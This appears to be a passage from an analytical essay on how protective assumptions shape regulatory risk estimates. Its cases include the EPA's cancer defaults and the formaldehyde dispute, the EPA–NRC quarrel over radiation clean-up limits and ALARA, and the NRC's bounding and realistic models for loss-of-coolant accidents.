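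He also distinguished uncertainty from variability. When nobody knows how dangerous a chemical is, a high estimate reduces the chance of underestimating the danger. But scientists may know that some people are ten times as sensitive as others, and then a high estimate protects those people. A critic who calls this second estimate exaggerated is really arguing about whom the law should protect.

Third, he distinguished the level of conservatism from the amount. The amount usually shrinks as scientists learn more, so pollution limits can loosen over time while the chance of having underestimated the risk stays the same.

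Finkel wanted the EPA to ask scientists which assumptions were plausible as general rules, and to adopt the most protective of them as the default. This would exclude some frightening models, such as one in which risk falls less than proportionately as the dose falls, so small doses are more dangerous than a straight line implies. That model might fit a few chemicals, but scientists did not think it plausible as a general rule.

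The EPA would abandon a default only when persuasive evidence, reflected in a general scientific consensus, showed that an alternative was now at "the conservative end of the spectrum of plausible assumptions". A less protective alternative would qualify only if scientists agreed that the old default was no longer plausible, not merely somewhat less likely than the alternative. Finkel rejected requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt because a single dissenting scientist could then block any change. He also rejected relying on a mere balance of evidence because the EPA might then have to reverse itself with each new study.

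A more protective alternative would need less support to replace the default, since it would only have to become plausible. Finkel acknowledged this asymmetry. He defended starting with a high estimate partly because he thought scientists had put much more effort into theories that lower risk estimates, such as the theory that some doses are harmless, than into theories that raise them, such as the theory that some chemicals are more dangerous in combination. If so, researchers will probably correct an estimate that starts too high, while one that starts too low may stay uncorrected for years.

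He also questioned whether using more data always brings an estimate closer to the truth. Suppose researchers test a chemical on male and female rats and mice, and one of the four groups is much more sensitive than the rest. Averaging all four makes the estimate worse if people resemble that group, but better if they resemble one of the others. An assessor who pools the data without knowing which group people resemble is also choosing which kind of error to risk.

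### Whether the standard is too high

McClellan and North were willing to let the EPA choose protective defaults, but they objected to also using protectiveness as the test for leaving a default. They called that test an "excessively high hurdle" for new science. They expected that researchers would see little point in studying how a chemical works if their results could not replace the default, and that risk estimates would stay at the highest plausible level.

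Their best argument seems to be that it is very hard to show that a model is implausible at doses where nobody can observe its effects. A straight line predicts very few cancers at low doses, so an ordinary study would find none whether the line was right or wrong. Under Finkel's rule, the line could remain the default for decades after most scientists preferred another model.

McClellan and North also feared that assessors would end up making policy. If an assessment produces one number based on conservative assumptions, whoever chooses the assumptions largely decides what gets regulated. They thought scientists were no better qualified than other citizens to make that choice. They wanted assessors to report the results of every plausible model, and they wanted managers who thought a default too cautious to override it openly, as a matter of policy.

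Finkel, who also wanted assessors to report distributions, answered that managers could already override a cautious estimate because of cost, feasibility or doubts about the science. He opposed declaring "as a matter of science" that a risk was acceptable just because a more reassuring model existed. The two sides were closer on this point than they sounded, because both would have answered the objection about policy by reporting more than one estimate. That objection applies to any single estimate, including one based on the newest theory.

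#### Formaldehyde in 1994

McClellan and North used formaldehyde to show what new science could do. Under the default, assessors related cancer in rats to the concentration of formaldehyde in the air. Researchers then measured how often formaldehyde had bound proteins to DNA in the animals' tissue, which shows how much of the gas gets to where tumours might start. The upper bound on the cancer risk at 1 ppm fell in two steps:

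| Basis of the estimate | Upper bound at 1 ppm | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the air (default) | 0.016 | 1 in 60 |
| Dose to tissue, measured in rats | 0.0028 | 1 in 360 |
| Dose to tissue, measured in monkeys | 0.00033 | 1 in 3,000 |

The final figure is about 48 times lower than the first. In all three cases the lower bound was zero.

This is good evidence for paying for research, but it does not count against Finkel's rule. Once scientists agree that a measurement of tissue dose is better than an assumption about it, the old assumption stops being plausible and the rule lets the EPA drop it. Finkel himself suggested that a model of how chemicals move through the body could become a default. All three figures are also upper bounds, so the amount of conservatism may have fallen while the level stayed about the same. (He did warn that assessors sometimes replace a cautious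 default with a new model whose inputs are only best guesses, which lowers the level without anyone deciding to.)

The measurements did not settle whether a small enough dose is harmless, which is the question that divides the two standards.

### How the policy quarrel moved

The OMB had attacked the agencies' methods before the committee reported. According to Belzer, the office complained in its 1990 *Regulatory Program* that "reasonable worst-case" assumptions could overstate the expected risk by several powers of ten. It also complained that assessors were hiding margins of safety in their estimates, when officials should be choosing those margins, and that the distortions led the government to spend money on trivial cancer risks while neglecting larger dangers.

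Belzer gave an extreme example of how the methods could fail. When deciding whether to classify waste from wood preserving as hazardous, the EPA published upper-bound cancer risks for each contaminant. These added up to a lifetime cancer risk of 42 for one person, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk is reasonable at low doses but will produce impossible probabilities at high ones, and adding many upper bounds together makes the error larger.

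The EPA defended its general approach in its 2004 staff paper, arguing that an agency responsible for public health should make sure it was unlikely to underestimate risks. Two years later the OMB proposed a bulletin of technical standards for federal risk assessments, which would have told agencies to highlight central estimates as well as high and low ones. The OMB asked the National Research Council to review the draft, and in January 2007 the Council's committee called it fundamentally flawed and recommended withdrawing it. The OMB withdrew the bulletin and issued more general principles later that year.

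Meanwhile, the EPA's test for leaving a default loosened. Finkel and Gray write that from about 1980 to 2010 the agency generally wanted "compelling evidence" before it replaced a default. More recently it has tended to use the assumption with the most evidence behind it, whether or not it is protective. The agency has never stated how much evidence is enough, although National Research Council committees asked it to in 1994 and 2009. Finkel and Gray compare the earlier test to the standard of proof in criminal trials and the later one to the standard in civil trials.

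Finkel and Gray also point out that some defaults favor a finding of no harm. If a study of exposed people suggests that a chemical raises their rate of disease, but the result isn't statistically significant, assessors will usually treat the study as negative, even if there is an 80% chance that the chemical does raise the rate. In 1998 a court threw out an EPA assessment of second-hand smoke, largely because the agency had relaxed this statistical test without properly explaining why. People who want the EPA to depart more readily from its protective defaults could ask it to do the same with its defaults about evidence, but Finkel and Gray knew of no serious effort to do so.

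### Formaldehyde from 2024 to 2026

The current dispute about formaldehyde depends largely on which of these tests is used. The EPA kept its cancer estimate in the 2024 evaluation despite criticism from its advisers. The December 2025 draft, which cites an executive order on "gold standard science", would drop the estimate and assume a threshold, treating 0.3 ppm as protective against all effects, including cancer.

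The EPA has evidence for a threshold. The World Health Organization concluded in 2010 that cells in rats' noses start to multiply abnormally at about 2 ppm of formaldehyde but not at about 1 ppm, even over long periods, and noted that studies of people had found no excess cancer of the upper throat at average exposures up to about 1 ppm. Health Canada judged in 2005 that the cancer risk was negligible at levels too low to cause irritation. The draft's level of 0.3 ppm is less than a third of the concentration that had no effect on the rats' cells.

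If the EPA only has to choose the better-supported theory, this evidence may well be enough. It probably is not enough under Finkel's rule, which would require scientists to agree that the opposing arguments are no longer plausible. California's scientists and others still argue that formaldehyde causes mutations and that long exposure adds to the risk.

UCSF PRHE's *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025) points out that the draft closely follows arguments the American Chemistry Council made in May 2024. This does not show that the arguments are wrong, but it fits Finkel's view that theories which lower a risk estimate rarely lack supporters. The public comment period closed on 2 February 2026, and according to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift in Regulatory Priorities*, the agency was still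 considering the draft after that.

#### Where a threshold would matter

Finkel and Gray argue that people spend too much effort on whether a threshold exists and too little on where it is. A threshold affects the benefit of a new limit only if it is higher than the exposure that would remain under that limit. If people's exposure would still be above the threshold, the reduction helps them even if a much smaller dose would be harmless.

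In 2015, for example, a consulting firm urged the EPA to assume a threshold for 1-bromopropane, a solvent. American workers were breathing an average of 60 ppm, and more than a third of workplace samples exceeded 62.5 ppm, a concentration at which rodents developed tumours at about nine times the normal rate. Even if there were a threshold far below that concentration, those workers would still have needed protection.

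Assuming a threshold in the wrong place can be dangerous. Finkel and Gray calculate that the highest dose at which researchers see no effect in animals may still cause cancer in about 5% of them, because the groups are too small to show it. Dividing that dose by 100 gives a supposedly safe level. If risk is proportional to dose in that range, the level carries a risk of about 1 in 2,000, even if people are no more sensitive than the animals. For someone 100 times as sensitive, the risk is the full 5%.

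In 2018, scientists proposed a limit of this kind for the flame retardant TBBPA. They took the lower bound on the dose that raised the tumour rate in animals by 10%, divided it by 100, and called the result a level of "no significant risk". If the added risk were proportional to the dose, that level would carry a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000.

This calculation does not carry over directly to formaldehyde, because the EPA starts from irritation in people rather than a tumour-free dose in animals, but the 1994 figures allow a rough comparison. If the risk is proportional to concentration below 1 ppm, the upper bound at 0.3 ppm is about 1 in 200 using the old default and about 1 in 10,000 using the monkey data. The second figure is at the top of the range the EPA usually accepts for air pollutants. A regulator who trusted the monkey data might therefore accept 0.3 ppm with or without a threshold,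 while one who trusted only the old default would have to be very sure that a threshold existed before accepting it.

#### Choosing between two incompatible theories

A manager may be told that formaldehyde carries no cancer risk at 0.3 ppm if one theory is right and a risk of *X* if the other is. If the second theory has probability *p*, the expected risk is *pX*. The whole 1994 committee, including Finkel, McClellan and North, opposed reporting only the expected risk. McClellan and North wanted the manager to be told *p* and *X* separately. Finkel preferred to keep the protective default until scientists agreed to abandon it.

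Finkel and Gray now suggest comparing the available actions by asking what would happen if officials treated a large risk as small, or a small risk as large. In their example, a waste site has a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 if the straight line is right, and at that risk the best choice is to remove the soil. At 1 in 100,000 it would be better to cover it, and below 1 in a million to leave it alone. To justify covering the soil instead of removing it, an experiment would have to leave no more than a 1% chance that the line was correct. Few experiments could do that, so officials may as well start removing the soil.

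This calculation multiplies *p* by *X*, so Finkel and Gray do rely on an expected value. This is consistent with their warning, because they use the expected value to compare actions, not to describe the risk. The calculation also answers much of McClellan and North's objection, because new evidence can gradually change the decision by lowering *p*, even while the default remains plausible.

The same method works for formaldehyde. A manager who gave the straight line a 10% chance of being right would estimate the expected risk at 0.3 ppm to be up to about 1 in 100,000 using the monkey data, or 1 in 2,000 using the old default. She might accept the first risk but not the second. To decide, she needs a probability that there is a threshold and an estimate of the cancer risk if there isn't one, but the EPA's draft would remove the cancer estimate.

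## Low-dose radiation and the dispute between the EPA and the NRC

The EPA and the NRC both assume that cancer risk from radiation rises in a straight line with dose, much as the EPA does for most carcinogenic chemicals. They still disagreed for decades about how much radiation people may receive from a nuclear site after clean-up, and each considered its own limit protective.

Regulators measure the biological effect of radiation in rem, or in millirem (thousandths of a rem). A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem. Natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays give the average American about 300 millirem a year, according to *Radiation Standards* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The clean-up limits in dispute were 15 and 25 millirem a year.

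### The straight line and its rivals

Under the *linear no-threshold model*, the added risk of cancer is the dose multiplied by a fixed slope, so doubling the dose doubles the added risk, and any dose above zero adds some. Scientists estimated the slope mainly from data on more than 85,000 survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2000 the GAO found no conclusive evidence of harm below a total dose of about 5 to 10 rem, so regulators assume the same slope holds from there down to zero.

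The NRC built its 1991 rules on the model as a matter of policy, because it saw no convincing evidence of a threshold and nobody fully understood the effects of small doses. Another argument for the model was that radiation damages DNA and cells sometimes repair the damage wrongly. A United Nations scientific committee concluded in 1994 that even the smallest doses could therefore be expected to cause some cancers, though perhaps too few for any study to detect.

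The rival models can agree with the line at high doses and differ enormously at low ones. Suppose they all agree that 10 rem gives one person in 200 a fatal cancer. At 100 millirem, a hundredth of that dose, they might give these risks (the square and square root are only illustrations of how a curve could bend):

| Model | Added risk at 100 millirem |
|---|---|
| Steeper at low doses (risk follows the square root of dose) | 1 in 2,000 |
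| Linear no-threshold | 1 in 20,000 |
| Shallower at low doses (risk follows the square of dose) | 1 in 2 million |
| Threshold at 1 rem | None |
| Hormesis (small doses are beneficial) | Below zero |

Studies of people can hardly distinguish these models at low doses, because cancer is so common. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood). Among *N* people, chance alone makes the number of these deaths vary by about 0.4 × √*N*. If each rem adds 5 deaths per 10,000 people, a dose of *D* rem adds 0.0005 × *D* × *N* deaths. For the added deaths to be twice the chance variation, a study needs about (1,600/*D*)² people. It therefore needs 25,600 people at 10 rem, 2.6 million at 1 rem and 256 million at 100 millirem, even if researchers know the normal cancer rate perfectly.

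The GAO and an outside expert reviewed 82 studies that compared cancer rates with natural background radiation around the world. Most found little or no sign of added cancer where background radiation was high. The best-known American study, published by Bernard Cohen in 1995, found that lung cancer was *less* common in counties with more radon. But *Radiation Standards*, Jones's (2000) testimony to Congress for the GAO, reports that epidemiologists criticised Cohen for comparing county averages instead of individuals. A small difference in smoking between counties could hide or reverse the apparent effect of radon.

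### Cautious assumption or best estimate

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice many governments follow, described the straight line in 1977 as a deliberately cautious assumption. Many of the regulators and scientists the GAO consulted agreed that it was unlikely to understate the risk. Others thought it might understate the risk, especially for fetuses and children.

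The line is protective compared with a threshold, but not compared with a curve that is steeper at low doses. Suppose a threshold has probability *t*, the square-root curve has probability *s*, and the line is otherwise correct. The expected risk at 100 millirem, as a multiple of the linear estimate, is then

(1 − *t* − *s*) + 10*s*

So the line overstates the expected risk only if a threshold is more than nine times as likely as the square-root curve. For a scientist who gave the threshold a 40% probability and the square-root curve 2%, the expected risk would be 78% of the linear estimate. If the square-root curve had a 5% probability instead, the expected risk would be 5% above the linear estimate. Someone who is fairly sure of a threshold can reasonably call the line conservative, but for most other people it should be close to the expected risk.

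The slope is less cautious than the upper limits that the EPA traditionally used for chemicals. It is usually a central estimate from human data, and scientists often reduce it for low doses because slow exposure gives cells more time to repair damage. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) used 5 deaths per 10,000 people per rem, which gives 350 deaths per 100,000 people exposed to 100 millirem a year for 70 years. A National Academy of Sciences committee had estimated in 1990 that the same yearly dose would kill 410 to 980 of every 100,000 men and 500 to 930 of every 100,000 women, so the GAO's 350 was below both ranges.

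Later evidence has mostly supported the linear model. The Academy's next full review, the BEIR VII report of 2006, estimated that a dose of 10 rem would cause cancer in about one person in 100, compared with 42 who would get it from other causes. About half of the added cancers would be fatal, or 5.7 deaths per 10,000 people per rem. The uncertainty was roughly a factor of two either way.

INWORKS, a study of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, tested the model on people who had received their doses slowly. Richardson and colleagues reported in 2023 that the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per 100 rem (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). If 20% of people would otherwise die of solid cancer, a dose of 1 rem would add roughly 10 deaths per 10,000 people, twice the GAO's figure, though this crude conversion ignores the delay before cancers appear. Among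 workers with less than 10 rem, the slope was roughly twice as steep, but the estimate was less precise.

In 2018 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, which advises American regulators, reviewed 29 studies and judged that 20 gave the linear model at least some support. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold was probably no higher than 1 rem.

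The line seems to be a reasonable best estimate for total doses of several rem, but it is still partly an assumption at the clean-up limits, where the lifetime dose is only 1 or 2 rem.

### 15 millirem or 25

The EPA wanted to limit people's exposure from a cleaned-up site to 15 millirem a year, and to protect groundwater separately with limits originally meant for drinking water, nominally 4 millirem a year. The NRC wanted a single limit of 25 millirem a year from soil, air, water and every other route. Multiplying each yearly dose by 70 years and by the GAO's 1994 coefficient gives the risk of a fatal cancer:

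| Yearly dose | Total over 70 years | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 millirem (EPA, groundwater) | 0.28 rem | 1 in 7,000 |
| 15 millirem (EPA, all routes) | 1.05 rem | 1 in 2,000 |
| 25 millirem (NRC, all routes) | 1.75 rem | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 millirem (NRC's general limit for the public) | 7 rem | 1 in 300 |
| 300 millirem (natural background) | 21 rem | 1 in 100 |

The GAO's rounding makes the gap between the two clean-up limits look slightly bigger than it is. The unrounded risks are 1 in 1,900 at 15 millirem a year and 1 in 1,140 at 25. How long people live at the site matters at least as much as which limit applies. Someone who received 25 millirem a year for 30 years would face a smaller risk than someone who received 15 millirem a year for 70 years.

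The EPA's position came from its experience with chemicals. The highest lifetime cancer risk it usually accepted for clean-ups, one in 10,000, corresponds to about 3 millirem a year using the GAO's coefficient, so both 25 and 15 millirem were too high by that standard. The GAO called the EPA's approach "bottom up" because the agency started from a strict goal and relaxed it where it was impractical.

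The NRC compared the limit with natural radiation. The 10-millirem difference between the two positions is less than the dose from two chest X-rays a year, and moving from the Gulf Coast to the Rocky Mountains changes a person's background dose by much more. The NRC took a "top down" approach, setting a looser limit and then expecting companies to go below it wherever they reasonably could.

Both comparisons were correct, so neither agency could persuade the other. A dose of 25 millirem is ordinary compared with the natural background, but under the linear model the background itself kills about one person in 100, so an ordinary dose is not necessarily harmless. The EPA's risk targets count a death from radiation the same as a death from benzene, but the agency usually builds more deliberate caution into its estimates for chemicals than into those for radiation, so meeting the same target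 does not provide the same degree of safety. Jones told Congress that the disagreement was about policy and not strictly about science.

#### Groundwater

The separate groundwater limits mattered more than the choice between 15 and 25 millirem a year. The EPA had calculated them in the 1970s as concentrations equivalent to 4 millirem a year, but better methods later showed that many were much stricter. The limit for tritium corresponded to about 0.9 millirem, for iodine-129 to 0.2 and for nickel-63 to 0.02. A few limits were well above 4 millirem. The agency read a 1996 law against weakening drinking-water standards as preventing it from raising any of the limits, so the unintended extra caution for nickel was hard to correct.

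The dispute was most prominent at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government planned to bury highly radioactive waste. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for advice, found a limit of 15 millirem consistent with its own recommendations but called the separate groundwater limits "scientifically unsupported". The EPA replied that it was protecting groundwater that a growing population might need for drinking and irrigation.

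#### What the stricter limits cost

The GAO collected estimates of the cost of cleaning soil to different levels, in millions of dollars:

| Site | 100 millirem | 25 millirem | 15 millirem | Strictest level studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada Test Site | 35 | 131 | 240 | 1,003 (5 millirem) |
| Brookhaven waste facility | 15.9 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 64.5 (1 millirem) |
| Typical nuclear power plant | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.44 (3 millirem) |
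| Typical metal extraction plant | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.33 | 13.86 (3 millirem) |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 millirem would have cost an extra $109 million in Nevada but only about $100,000 at a typical power plant. The EPA expected the great majority of clean-ups that met the NRC's standard to meet its own too. Maine demanded 10 millirem plus a groundwater limit of 4, and the owner of a closed power plant there said it could comply.

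#### How the dispute ended

The agencies had come close to agreement in 1994, when the NRC considered adopting 15 millirem and separate groundwater limits. The NRC chose 25 millirem instead after further analysis and public comments. The EPA drafted its own rule in 1995 and withdrew it the next year because other agencies objected. In 1997 the EPA issued the same numbers as non-binding guidance for Superfund, while the NRC made 25 millirem binding on the companies it licensed. A company could therefore satisfy the NRC and still face a review by the EPA.

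The EPA won at Yucca Mountain, because the law required the NRC to follow its standard. The final standard, issued in 2001, kept both the 15-millirem limit and the groundwater limits. The agencies never settled on a common number, but in 2002 they agreed that at other sites the EPA would normally leave NRC-licensed clean-ups to the NRC, which would consult the EPA if contamination exceeded certain levels.

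### Caution below the limit

The NRC's defence of its looser limit depended on a second rule, which requires companies to keep doses *as low as reasonably achievable* (ALARA). A plant that already meets the legal limit must still reduce exposure if the cost is reasonable, for example by adding shielding or planning a repair so that workers spend less time near a reactor.

One way to decide what is reasonable is to put a price on the dose. A person-rem is a dose of 1 rem to one person, or of 100 millirem to each of ten people. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a cost threshold. At the GAO's coefficient, that threshold values preventing a death at about $10 million. A company would take every precaution that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem avoided and could refuse the rest.

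Applying this rule to the clean-up costs gives a different answer at each site, so neither 15 nor 25 millirem is the best limit for all four. Reducing the limit from 25 to 15 millirem saves each lifelong resident up to 0.7 rem, worth $3,640. At a typical power plant, the stricter clean-up is worthwhile if about 27 people will spend their lives there at the limit. The number needed is about 310 at the metal extraction plant, 1,040 at Brookhaven and 30,000 at the Nevada Test Site, which is in a desert. Adjusting the 1990s costs for inflation would roughly double these numbers.

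If the linear model is right and companies use a sensible price for avoided dose, ALARA is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It becomes protective conservatism when the true risk at low doses is smaller than the linear model predicts, or when companies spend more than that price to avoid trouble with inspectors. The NRC says companies often overspend for this reason. Companies' own price thresholds vary widely and are generally well above the NRC's figure.

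### From the 2021 refusal to the 2026 proposal

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop using the linear model. The petitioners argued that small doses were good for people. They wanted to raise the yearly limit for workers from 5 rem to 10, raise the limit for the public a hundredfold to the same level, and end special protection for children and pregnant women. Anyone at the new limit would have received in one year about as much radiation as the studies can already link to cancer.

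The NRC refused the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis as a basis for regulation and noted that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported it. It answered the complaint that ALARA was too expensive by saying that the rule required reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed. The order, which also aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to AIP. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Energy Department has since stopped using ALARA. The department's authority mostly covers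 its own sites, staff and contractors, whereas the NRC regulates commercial reactors, hospitals and laboratories.

The NRC's proposal, published on 1 July 2026, would remove ALARA from all of the agency's regulations but keep the linear model, because the agency found no alternative with enough scientific support. The agency also rejected a system of fixed limits for cancer because there is no agreed dose below which radiation does not cause cancer. The main dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same, although companies could apply for exceptions. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the limits on radioactive releases would rise.

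The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which companies take more precautions as doses pass each of several set levels below the limit. Public comments were due by 31 August 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). The NRC had not issued a final rule as of 27 August, when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on the plan.

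#### The case for removing ALARA

The NRC mainly argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point. "Reasonable" means different things to different inspectors, so a company that fears punishment may adopt any measure that reduces the dose, however little good it does. The agency adds that very small doses may do no harm at all, and that discouraging nuclear power may hurt society more than the radiation would. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters, "We’re just removing the ambiguity." He expects the change to help companies designing new, smaller reactors more than existing plants.

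Some supporters go further. In E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, said there was "really no evidence" of harm at the current limits of 100 millirem a year for the public and 5 rem for workers. This is evidential conservatism, and it is more persuasive for the public limit than for the worker limit. No feasible study could detect the effect of 100 millirem, so we can infer little from the lack of evidence. But a worker at the legal limit would accumulate 10 rem in two years, and INWORKS found more cancer deaths among workers as their total doses rose, even below 10 rem.

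#### The case for keeping it

Representative Diana DeGette, a senior Democrat on health policy, told AIP that eliminating ALARA would be "reckless". Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses. The NRC answers that its limits are protective enough on their own and that companies may keep their existing programmes.

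This answer is hard to reconcile with the linear model, which the NRC is keeping. On that model, reducing a dose from 50 millirem to 20 prevents as much cancer as reducing it from 150 to 120. Under the graded approach, precautions below the limit are meant to ensure that nobody exceeds it, which makes sense only if the risk below the limit is negligible or too expensive to reduce. Lifetime exposure at the public limit carries a risk of 1 in 300 on the GAO's coefficient. In 2000 the average American received only about 0.1 millirem a year from the nuclear industry, but the rules in force then included ALARA.

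The NRC's figures give a rough test of whether the change is worthwhile. The agency expects the proposal to save companies $9.53 million a year and regulators about $950,000. At $5,200 per person-rem, the savings would equal the harm if the rule raised everyone's combined dose by about 2,000 person-rem a year, or 20 millirem each for 100,000 people. The linear model predicts that this would cause about one extra cancer death per year of exposure. The savings leave out benefits that the agency could not quantify. Those benefits could be much larger if the change led to many more reactors, but would be smaller if, as Nieh expects, little changes at existing plants.

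The NRC could also have kept ALARA and set a fixed price per person-rem, so that companies and inspectors would know when to stop reducing doses. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), some experts favour naming a dose that is "below regulatory concern" instead. The NRC considered clarifying what ALARA requires but concluded that this would not solve the problem for good, because companies and inspectors had been interpreting the rule too strictly for so long.

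## Bounding and realistic models in nuclear safety

The NRC has to judge computer models of accidents that have rarely or never happened, and engineers can build such models in two ways. In a *bounding analysis*, they set every uncertain input to an unfavourable value and check whether the reactor still meets the safety limit, without having to estimate how likely that result is. In a *best-estimate analysis*, they choose realistic inputs, estimate how uncertain the result is, and check whether a high percentile of it meets the limit.

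### Appendix K and the 1988 amendment

A loss-of-coolant accident begins when a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive fission products keep giving off *decay heat*, so emergency pumps have to refill the core. If the pumps are too slow, the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) overheats. The NRC requires reactor owners to show by calculation that the cladding would not exceed 2,200°F.

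According to NRC staff, the agency at first accepted only a largely bounding calculation with about 40 required or acceptable features. The current text, eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, requires analysts to consider breaks of every size up to the largest pipe in the cooling system. They must also assume the most damaging single failure of emergency cooling equipment. They normally assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, in case its instruments read low, and that decay heat is 1.2 times the value in a 1971 draft industry standard.

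Decay heat is proportional to the power the reactor was running at, so these last two margins together multiply the estimate by 1.224. If the decay heat calculated from the standard is 60 megawatts at some moment, the owner must show that the emergency system can handle about 73 megawatts.

By 1988, research had shown that the cladding would stay much cooler in a real accident than these calculations predicted. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC announced that owners could use a realistic model instead if they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. It considered a 95% probability high enough. In Finkel's terms, this threshold fixed the level of conservatism but not the amount.

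Suppose a bounding calculation gives a peak temperature of 2,150°F, while a realistic one gives 1,500°F with a 95th percentile of 1,800°F. Both results are below the 2,200°F limit, but the realistic calculation raises the apparent margin from 50 degrees to 400, and the owner may ask to run the reactor at higher power. The NRC expected such requests and estimated that a 5% increase in power would have a negligible effect on risk.

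The agency said the old rule was unnecessarily restricting some reactors and making electricity more expensive. It also argued that inaccurate calculations could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for example, it had asked the industry for more realistic models of small pipe breaks. Engineers who prepare only for an exaggerated large break may learn little about the small breaks that operators are more likely to face.

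One commenter objected that the amendment was illegal because it was based solely on saving money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that safety factors exist because of uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty falls, which frees money for safety improvements elsewhere. This is a good argument in principle, but the agency admitted that it could not easily quantify the safety benefits. It also judged large breaks so improbable that the choice of model had little effect on public risk, which limits both the harm and the good the change could do.

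The NRC let owners keep using Appendix K indefinitely. Bounding analysis works well as a first screen, because an owner whose reactor passes with pessimistic inputs has little to gain from a more realistic model unless they want to run it at higher power.

#### An error inside a cautious model

Research had also found a mistake in the other direction. Appendix K had approved a formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, for how quickly heat passes from the cladding to the surrounding fluid. Under some conditions the formula overstates the cooling and so underestimates the cladding temperature.

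The NRC removed the formula from its approved list but let owners keep it in already approved models, because the rest of each model more than made up for the formula's error. If changes to a model lower its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, the owner can no longer use the formula under the conditions where it errs. Without this limit, an owner could remove the cautious assumptions that compensated for the error and use the apparent margin to raise the reactor's power.

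The agency also requires owners to add up the sizes of errors regardless of direction when they report them. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 40°F, the total is 80°F, which is over the 50°F threshold for reporting within 30 days. The Federal Register notice explains that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) allowed plant owners to assume a smaller power margin. The current text of Appendix K lets them do so if they show that the smaller margin covers the error in their instruments. NRC staff also planned to replace the 1971 decay-heat standard with one from 1994, but as of August 2026 Appendix K still required 1.2 times the 1971 values.

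### Containment pressure

A bounding analysis works only if engineers know which value of each input is unfavourable, and that can depend on which part of the accident they are studying. For example, steam from a broken pipe raises the pressure inside the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Engineers should assume a high pressure when checking whether the building might burst, but a low one when checking whether the core will cool.

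Water can refill the core only as fast as steam escapes. Steam is less dense at low pressure, so less mass flows through the pipes for the same pressure difference. The mass escaping each second is roughly proportional to the square root of the steam's density, and the density is roughly proportional to the pressure. Suppose the pressure would really be 2 atmospheres, but the analyst assumes a more violent accident that produces 4, to be safe. The model then lets about √2, or 1.4, times as much steam escape, so the water may appear to rise up to 40% faster than it would, which makes the core look safer.

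Appendix K therefore forbids analysts to assume too high a pressure when they calculate how well the core cools. They must also include the effect of all equipment installed to reduce the pressure, such as water sprays. Here it is pessimistic to assume that safety equipment works, although that assumption is usually optimistic.

For some other inputs, the rule requires analysts to find the unfavourable value by trial. For the discharge coefficient, which describes how freely fluid escapes through the break, they must try at least three values between 0.6 and 1.0. If the cladding gets hottest at the low end, they must keep lowering the coefficient until they find the maximum temperature. They must also assume that the main coolant pumps are either jammed or spinning freely, whichever gives the higher temperature. The search grows quickly as inputs are added. Ten inputs with two possible values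 each have 1,024 combinations, and testing the inputs one at a time may not reveal the worst one.

### What cautious inputs can hide

Appendix K is used to check whether a temperature limit is met. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts list the ways an accident could happen and estimate the frequency and consequences of each, partly to find out what is worth fixing. According to a staff letter to the EPA (NRC (1999)), the NRC's 1995 policy on these assessments was to reduce unnecessary conservatism and be as realistic as practicable. Navaie cites two later NRC documents, Regulatory Guide 1.174 and NUREG-1855, as examples of nuclear regulators analysing uncertainty explicitly instead of relying on point estimates.

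A worst-case input can hide increases in risk because it cannot get any worse. In a hypothetical example, a reactor loses power once in 10,000 years, and its core then melts if a backup pump fails. If the pump fails 5% of the time, the core melts 5 times in a million years. An analyst with no data on the pump might assume that it always fails, which raises the estimate to 100 times in a million years. The pump makes no difference in that model, so the owner could stop maintaining it without changing the estimate. In the realistic model, the estimate would quadruple if the pump's failure rate rose from 5% to 20%.

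The cautious figure also makes other dangers look unimportant. If a second kind of accident happens 4 times in a million years, it accounts for 44% of the risk of a meltdown in the realistic model but only 4% in the cautious one. A manager who relied on the cautious model might reject a repair that would prevent nearly half of all meltdowns.

Cautious inputs are still useful for deciding what to leave out of an analysis. If the core would melt only once in a billion years even with a pump that always failed, analysts hardly need to know how reliable the pump is. However, they have to be sure that the input is unfavourable, and the example of containment pressure shows that this can be difficult. They should also add up the risks they leave out, because a hundred accidents that each fall just below a cut-off may matter together.

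### SOARCA

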